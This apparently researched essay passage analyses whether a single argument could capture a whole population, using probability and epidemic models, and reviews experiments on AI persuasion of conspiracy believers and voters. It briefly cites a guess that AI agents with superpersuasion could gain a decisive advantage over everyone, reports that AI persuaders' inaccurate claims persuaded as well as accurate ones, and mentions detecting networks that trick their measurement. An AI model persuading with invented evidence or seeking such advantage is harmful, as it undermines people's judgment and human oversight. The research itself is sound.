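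*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a January 2024 memo by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, applies this worry to the long reflection. It calls a value system *viral* for a person if merely considering it gives her more than a 50% chance of adopting it permanently. A value system is *bad* for her if it is at most 1% as good as the one she would reach by a perfect process of reflection. A trap is both viral and bad. Euclid's proof permanently persuades most people who follow it, but it isn't a trap, because the theorem is true and mathematicians would still listen to someone who had found a mistake.

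The memo cites Christianity and Islam as evidence that viral value systems exist, but notes that missionaries often had power and better technology. The spread of these religions shows that a set of values can gain billions of followers and keep them for centuries. But most followers grew up in their religion, and many other people have heard its claims and not converted. Neither religion converts anywhere near half of the people who merely consider it.

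In a 2025 essay, Forethought raised a similar possibility about factual beliefs. It suggested that some ideas might be so potent that anyone who considers them will probably adopt them. If such an idea also discouraged further change, people might never abandon it, as with an "epistemic black hole". The essay doesn't estimate how likely this is.

In the *Dialogue* with Davidad, Alfour defined a related ability, superpersuasion, as being able to convince any of 90% of humans, in less than five minutes, to do most actions. Davidad guessed that there was a 20–60% chance that today's AI agents could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else if they had this ability. Alfour's definition doesn't require changing what people believe. A caller might talk a clerk into opening a safe without changing any of her values, and she might regret it an hour later. The definition also allows a different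 approach to each person and excludes 10% of humans, or about 800 million people.

### What the fear assumes

For one argument to capture a population, all of the following must be true:

1. Some input would lead most members of *this* population to adopt a certain view.
2. Somebody finds it, or it turns up by chance.
3. Most members encounter it.
4. Its effect lasts and keeps them from reconsidering.
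5. Nobody who escapes the effect is able to reverse it.

Yudkowsky's conclusion that no argument persuades every possible mind is compatible with all of these fears, because one argument could still persuade a whole population if the minds that resist it are outside that population. There are fewer than 2³³ living humans, far fewer than the two to the trillionth power minds in Yudkowsky's example.

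There is little evidence that a suitable input exists for humans. The inputs that work on almost everybody, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, have had shallow effects. Those with deep effects have worked slowly, like a religious upbringing, or on few people, like the *Pokémon* flashes. People can also be hard to persuade with a good argument. Forethought notes that an argument someone would accept after millions of years of thought may have no effect on them in an afternoon, and compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

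None of this rules out an input that nobody has found yet. The 2024 memo points out that people have explored only a tiny part of the space of possible ideas, and that a superintelligent AI could search it by introducing ideas to simulated people. This would require a good simulation of a person, which nobody has.

The timing could make this worse. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI able to disrupt a society's reasoning may arrive before AI able to help govern the disruption. According to *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, the paper still expects AI to improve reasoning overall, but greatly underestimates how turbulent the change would be.

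The requirement that the effect prevent revision is also hard to meet. A value system can forbid its followers to consider any other, but the memo concedes that this doesn't work well at present, because people often break their own rules and read forbidden material. Each new generation of children also has to be persuaded. AI systems might follow such a rule more strictly, and new copies would already be persuaded.

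Since the fear needs all five premises, it can be unlikely even if each of them is plausible. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 33%, and at 50% each it would be 3%. These figures don't measure the real risk. The chances have to be conditional because anyone who could find an input that converts most people could probably also design it to last and to make converts distrust everyone else.

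### Copies and individuals

The risk depends heavily on whether people's defences fail together. Suppose 10,000 people encounter the same input, and each has a 1% chance of being immune. If these chances are independent, about 100 people will be immune on average, and the probability that nobody is immune is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If the 10,000 are copies of one mind, either all are immune or none is, and the probability that all are captured is 99%.

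Populations can also fall between these extremes. The table assumes that members of a group are identical and that different groups are independent.

| Make-up of the 10,000 | Chance that nobody is immune |
|---|---|
| 10,000 different minds | 2 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 1,000 groups of 10 copies | 1 in 23,000 |
| 100 groups of 100 copies | 37% |
| 10 groups of 1,000 copies | 90% |
| 10,000 copies of one mind | 99% |

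The average number of immune members is 100 in every row, so the average doesn't show how safe a population is. Even with a hundred different designs, the chance that everyone succumbs is more than one in three.

Humans fall somewhere between identical copies and fully independent minds. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that all humans share some weakness and that each person independently has a 2% chance of being immune to it. She still gives any particular person a 1% chance of immunity, but the probability of total capture is now about 50%, because it depends almost entirely on whether the weakness is universal. It therefore matters how evenly people respond to the same message, which experimenters have begun to measure.

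A few holdouts may not prevent capture. If 100 people in a population of 10,000 held out, they would lose any vote by 99 to 1. But a handful of mathematicians who find a mistake in a famous proof can change everyone's opinion, because other mathematicians will check what they say. Holdouts' ability to reverse a mistake therefore depends less on their number than on whether the converts will still listen to them.

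### If an idea spread like a disease

So far everybody has encountered the input. A simple epidemic model covers ideas that pass from person to person. Suppose that each convert makes the case to two people chosen at random, and that everyone who isn't immune accepts it on first hearing. Let *z* be the share of the population that eventually converts. An average person then hears the case 2*z* times, and the chance of never hearing it is e⁻²ᶻ. If nobody is immune,

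*z* = 1 − e⁻²ᶻ,

which gives *z* ≈ 0.80. The idea misses about a fifth of the population because the later converts spend much of their effort on people who have already converted.

If 40% are immune, the equation becomes *z* = 0.6 × (1 − e⁻²ᶻ), and about 19% convert. If immunity protected only the immune, the figure would be 48%. It is lower because converts spend some of their efforts on immune people and so reach fewer of the others. Once half the population is immune, each convert gains at most one new convert on average, and the idea stops spreading. But if only 1% are immune, as in the earlier example, it still converts 78%.

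Broadcasting removes the indirect protection. If everyone hears the idea on the same evening, as Japanese households saw the *Pokémon* episode, the entire 60% without immunity converts.

Beliefs would spread more slowly than germs for several reasons. People often change their lives only after several friends have done so. If everyone in the model had to hear the case from two different converts before accepting it, an idea that started with a few people would die out, because almost nobody would hear it twice. People who disagree also argue back, so the rebuttal can spread too, and converts can change their minds. And while a virus copies itself fairly exactly, people paraphrase, so an input that depends on precise wording might stop working when summarised.

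Other differences would help an idea spread. Someone with flu is infectious for about a week, but a believer can recruit for fifty years. AI systems can also pass on a text exactly, so paraphrase doesn't change it. The model helps show how immune people can protect others, but its percentages don't predict how far any real idea would spread.

### Protections and what they cost

The 2024 memo explains why protection is difficult. To find better values, people need something like a duty to listen, which means considering any new value system that might be much better than their own. But to avoid traps, they must not even consider the ideas that would trap them. The best ideas will probably be viral too, since people are generally easier to convince of truths than of falsehoods. To do both, people would have to tell good viral ideas from bad ones before considering either.

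The memo's suggestions include arranging society so that all ideas become less viral. In the epidemic model, halving the number of people each convert talks to, from two to one, would stop the dangerous idea. The same halving would also stop a good idea whose supporters would otherwise have talked to 1.6 people each.

Keeping minds varied makes it less likely that they all fail together, provided that they differ in the features the input exploits. But people with very different starting assumptions are also harder to persuade with good arguments, as Iris was when red balls kept coming up. A population might therefore protect itself from capture by making agreement harder. The *Dialogue* includes the more limited proposal that some people refuse to use language models at all, as a hedge against "memetic compromise". These people would lose whatever the models could teach them, and would help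 only if others later took their advice.

A society could also give a new argument to 100 of its 10,000 members and watch them for a few years before exposing the rest. In the worst case, it would lose 1% of its members instead of nearly all of them. If all 100 are convinced, the argument could be either excellent or dangerous, so observers would have to check whether the converts can still state the objections fairly and respond to new evidence. The delay matters little in a reflection lasting 10,000 years, but it would be terrible if slavery were still going on and the argument were a sound case against it.

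MacAskill suggested to the memo's author that society could run many versions of the reflection in separate parts of the universe. Suppose that 10 of 100 versions arrive at good values and 90 fall into traps. If the successful versions could trade with the others, the good values might still end up 90% satisfied everywhere. This depends on the trapped societies wanting things that can be provided with few resources. A society trapped into wanting to convert everyone else would be a poor trading partner, and even negotiating with it might be risky.

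Another proposal is to screen arguments before people hear them. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center study how to tell from a neural network's internal workings whether it scored well by doing its job or by tricking the measurement. The memo's version would apply a similar test to a simulated human. People could hear an argument if the simulation was convinced by following reasoning that seemed sound, but the screen would flag any argument that triggered an exploit in the simulated brain.

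Even an accurate screen would block many good arguments. Suppose one new argument in every 1,000 is a trap, and the screen catches 99% of traps but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 arguments, it would stop 99 traps and 4,995 harmless arguments, about 50 for every trap caught, and one trap would still get through. The screen might also wrongly block the most valuable arguments, because one that overturns a basic assumption may affect a brain in unusual ways. Whoever ran the screen would have great power over what everyone else could think about, and would need a way to tell good reasons from exploits, a distinction that is hardest to draw in ethics.

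The memo also considers zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that can convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. If Alice and Bob agree that good values must have a certain property, Alice could prove to Bob that her new value system has it without telling him what the system is, so he wouldn't have to consider something that might be a trap. But this works only for properties that they can define precisely and agree on in advance, so it could never show Bob that he had chosen the wrong property.

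The easiest protection is a habit many people already have, which is to not accept an argument just because they can't answer it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalled reading Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. He decided that on such subjects he would accept what professors of archaeology believed, even when he couldn't answer an argument against them.

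Alexander defends this as good Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a reader gives a strange theory a 1% chance of being true. If 90% of true theories of this kind have a convincing book arguing for them, but only 30% of false ones do, reading one should raise her estimate to about 3%. If false theories have convincing books as often as true ones, her estimate should stay at 1%. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but he thinks it would be a mistake for most people, nearly all the time, to act on every argument they can't refute.

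A law student who commented on the reposted *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* gave the example of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the United States Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. The student had found the legal and scientific arguments of the time very convincing. Only one judge, Pierce Butler, dissented. He wrote no opinion, so nobody knows whether he had an answer to those arguments or just refused to accept their conclusion.

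Alexander thinks that people without the habit are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he acknowledges that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. A population with both kinds of people gets a rough form of staggered exposure, since some members try out new arguments while the others wait to see what happens. This fails if the cautious members never change their minds. The habit protects whatever people already believe, so if a population had adopted a bad view, the habit would lead it to ignore the argument that could correct it.

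## Experiments since 2023 on how evenly persuasion works

Whether one argument could persuade a whole population depends partly on how similarly its members respond to the same message. Nobody has an irresistible argument to test, but researchers have tried ordinary ones on tens of thousands of people. Their experiments measure average changes of opinion well, but provide weaker evidence about how much individuals differ from the average.

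### Moving together while staying apart

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the American political scientist Alexander Coppock argued that facts and arguments move nearly everyone a little in the intended direction. In his experiments, the opinions of young and old people, and of Republicans and Democrats, shifted by similar amounts. A newspaper article or video advertisement typically shifts opinion by about five percentage points, and a third to a half of that shift remains ten days later.

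Some psychologists had expected unwelcome evidence to make people hold their views more firmly. Coppock found no case of this in his experiments, though he thinks it has probably happened. He makes an exception for news about who supports a policy, because when people learn that Republicans in Congress favour a bill, Republicans usually like it more and Democrats like it less.

In one experiment, 860 online workers and 518 policy professionals rated their support for a flat income tax from 1 to 7. A randomly chosen group first read an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of the tax. Among the online workers, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among the professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats.

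Coppock regards such differences as mild, and they don't threaten his claim that both parties move in the same direction. But they matter to anyone who hopes a shared argument will bring people together. Among the online workers, the party that already liked the tax more moved twice as far, so the article widened the gap between the parties by about 0.6 points. The gap would have stayed the same even if everyone had moved equally, so an argument can shift a whole population without making its members agree.

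### What an average can hide

Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 0 to 100, and a message raises the average rating by five points. Everyone may have moved by five points, or ten people may have moved by fifty while the other ninety, seemingly immune to the message, didn't move at all.

Researchers can distinguish a message that moves everyone a little from one that moves a few people a lot by measuring how much the changes in ratings vary from person to person. Ratings change even when nobody tries to persuade people, so researchers need a control group to measure this background variation. Suppose the changes in the control group have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the message adds five points for everyone, the changes in the treated group will have the same standard deviation. If it adds fifty points for one person in ten and none for the rest, the standard deviation will be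 about 18, provided that the background variation is unrelated to who is persuaded.

Asking people for their opinions beforehand also helps. Suppose that half of a group would be at 40 and half at 60 without the message, and that half are at 45 and half at 65 with it. Everyone may have risen by five points, or the people at 40 may have jumped to 65 while the people at 60 fell to 45, which also raises the average by five. Earlier ratings would usually show which happened.

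No experiment can observe how a person who received a persuasive message would have answered that same day without it. The most informative data would come from giving the same people many messages on different subjects, with control conversations in between, to see whether the same individuals resist every time. Averages for men and women, or for left and right, are less useful because each group may contain both people who changed their minds and people who didn't.

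### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Most then discussed the theory with the language model GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, about eight minutes in all. The model had instructions to change their minds. A control group talked to the model about something else.

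The conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, belief had not significantly recovered. But even after discussing their own reasons for believing their theory, only 27% of people ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they thought the theory more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group.

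The researchers also estimated the average effect for people with different combinations of age, trust, political views and other characteristics, and the reductions ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points. People with more trust in AI and public institutions tended to move further. The effect was smaller, about six points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world. This fits Coppock's finding that different groups move in the same direction, but the size of the effect varied about threefold, too much to call the movement parallel.

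In 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers about problems with the study. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still found an average reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The average effect therefore looks secure. The figures in points above come from the original analysis, and the range between groups is the least certain of them.

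Individual responses vary much more than these group averages. The researchers put their chatbot, DebunkBot, on a public website. Dollman (2025) examined what visitors did in *Debunkbot Analysis*. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of the theory they had described, 23% were exactly as certain and 17% were more certain. The most common pattern, at 9%, was complete certainty both before and after.

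The chatbot may not have backfired on all of the 17% of people who gave a higher number the second time. The website had no control group, so some of them might have done so anyway. Visitors had also chosen to test themselves against a "debunking" machine, and some were probably joking, since a few named the theory that birds aren't real. The figures show how much individual answers can vary around an average, but not how much of that variation the chatbot caused.

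New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes later experiments in which researchers tried a similar chatbot on 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy theories about very recent events, namely the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot could counter these theories too, although investigators still knew little about what had happened.

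### How much comes from tailoring

Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because they gave everyone the same rebuttal, even though believers had different reasons. If so, their chatbot succeeded by finding a different argument for each person. *Just the facts*, a follow-up experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversations to find out what made them work, and the effect persisted under most of the changes.

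Political experiments give a clearer measure of tailoring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers varied what the models knew about each person, how they argued and how much computing power was used to train them.

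| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Use information about the person | 0.4 |
| Use ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tell the model to give facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Let people converse instead of reading a 200-word message | 2.9–3.6 |

Information about the person added surprisingly little. It included their initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. But a model can also adapt to what someone says during a conversation, so the figure of 0.4 points probably understates the effect of tailoring.

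The short messages give a better idea of the limit because they couldn't respond to the reader. They still moved opinion by about seven points, roughly two-thirds as much as conversations with the same models. The remaining third includes any benefit from responding to the person, but some of it may come from the conversations containing more information than 200 words could hold. So on these issues, most of the effect came from material that didn't depend on who was reading it.

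That makes these cases look more like one argument that works on many people than a different argument for each person. But the argument works only weakly. Even when the models were told to use facts and evidence, they moved opinion by an average of 10.6 points. A month after conversations with one of the models, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

### AI against expert persuaders

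In newer experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had strong financial incentives. The researchers analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the political experiments, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, usually for about 15 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a human.

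| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI had an advantage mainly because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

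Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. The AI's method therefore has something in common with an exploit, though nothing here suggests that it had found a phrase that bypasses people's judgment. This result is about false premises, not false conclusions, so it doesn't settle the matter, but someone who can invent evidence can usually invent it for either side.

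On differences between people, the researchers mostly report how far the AI outperformed human persuaders. It led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. These figures don't show how evenly the AI itself persuaded people, since its lead could be constant even if some people were much easier to persuade than others.

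Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after a fifteen-minute conversation with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Just over half still did not support it, and some of those who did may have needed to move only a few points to cross the middle of the scale.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence out of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

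This falls far short of compelling assent. Most of the change had gone after several months, though the two points that remained are some evidence that the conversations had changed people's opinions and not just their answers that day. The conspiracy experiments found more lasting effects but followed people for only two months. The difference may arise because people keep hearing both sides of a political dispute, whereas they may not encounter a piece of evidence again after learning it was false.

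### Whether similar advisers make people more alike

Many people consult chatbots without anybody intending to persuade them. If different chatbots give similar answers, their users' views may become more alike, depending on how the answers affect them. Suppose three people's views on some question are at 20, 50 and 80. If advice moves each of them up by five points, the outer two remain 60 points apart. If it instead moves each person a tenth of the way towards 60, their views shift to 24, 51 and 78, and the gap shrinks to 54. After ten rounds it would be about 21.

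Coppock's results resemble the first pattern. The newer experiments contain a hint of the second, because the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who started fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among those who started fairly favourable. But people who already agree have less room to move, which Hackenburg and colleagues note may explain part of the difference.

It is also unclear how similar the chatbots' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity in the long run. In its main example, models asked for a metaphor about time gave responses that fell into just two clusters.

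Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example by several methods, including labelling what each response compared time to, and didn't find two clusters. They also objected that the paper used the similarity between responses to unrelated requests as its baseline. Two metaphors about time will naturally have more in common than a metaphor about time and a recipe for soup. Much of the reported similarity came from answering the same request, though some remained after they accounted for this. Changing the instructions reliably made the responses more varied, so the models don't necessarily need retraining. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

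The evidence about shared mistakes is more worrying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options and equally likely wrong answers, this would happen a third of the time by chance. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base design. It was also higher between more accurate models, which suggests that models make more similar mistakes as they improve. According to the paper, however, some wrong answers are nearly right, so good models may agree on them because they share partial knowledge.

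A second opinion is less useful when advisers share mistakes. Suppose two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, and a cautious person acts only when they agree. If their errors are independent and there are three equally tempting wrong answers, they will agree on a wrong one about once in 300 questions. But if the second adviser is wrong half the time when the first is wrong, and they then choose the same wrong answer two-thirds of the time, they will mislead her about once in 30 questions. These rates are invented, but they show how someone could consult several chatbots and get much less protection than she expected, as happened with the image networks that failed together.

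None of this measures how the advice affects the people who receive it. Some may ignore it, and two people can draw different conclusions from the same answer. To find out, researchers would need to follow people who use the same chatbot, different chatbots or none, and check whether their opinions become more similar over time.

### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all the persuasion experiments tested a single short conversation about a subject the researchers had chosen or approved. Most participants were paid volunteers. Many conspiracy theories are false, so a chatbot has plenty of evidence to use against them. Changing someone's opinion about a tax, or about who shot a politician, is very different from changing what they ultimately care about. An argument about the value of life or suffering might move people much less, or divide them more.

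The researchers also did little to search for the most persuasive message. In the most ambitious attempt, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then chose the best of at least twelve candidates at every turn. This added 2.3 points for models they had trained for conversation themselves, but only about 0.6 for models that companies had already developed. The search was tiny compared with the ones that produce adversarial pictures.

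Repeated conversations might have a larger effect. If the 1.9 points that remained after several months were permanent, and each new conversation added another 1.9, seven conversations would leave a lasting change as large as the immediate effect of one. Either assumption could easily be wrong. Later conversations might add less as people get used to the arguments, or more as they come to trust the chatbot.

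Participants also had no chance to reflect for years or to talk with one another about what they had heard before giving their first verdict. Discussion might protect them, since one person who knows that a claim is false could warn the others. It might also lead them to agree on a mistake, as in Sherif's dark-room experiment.
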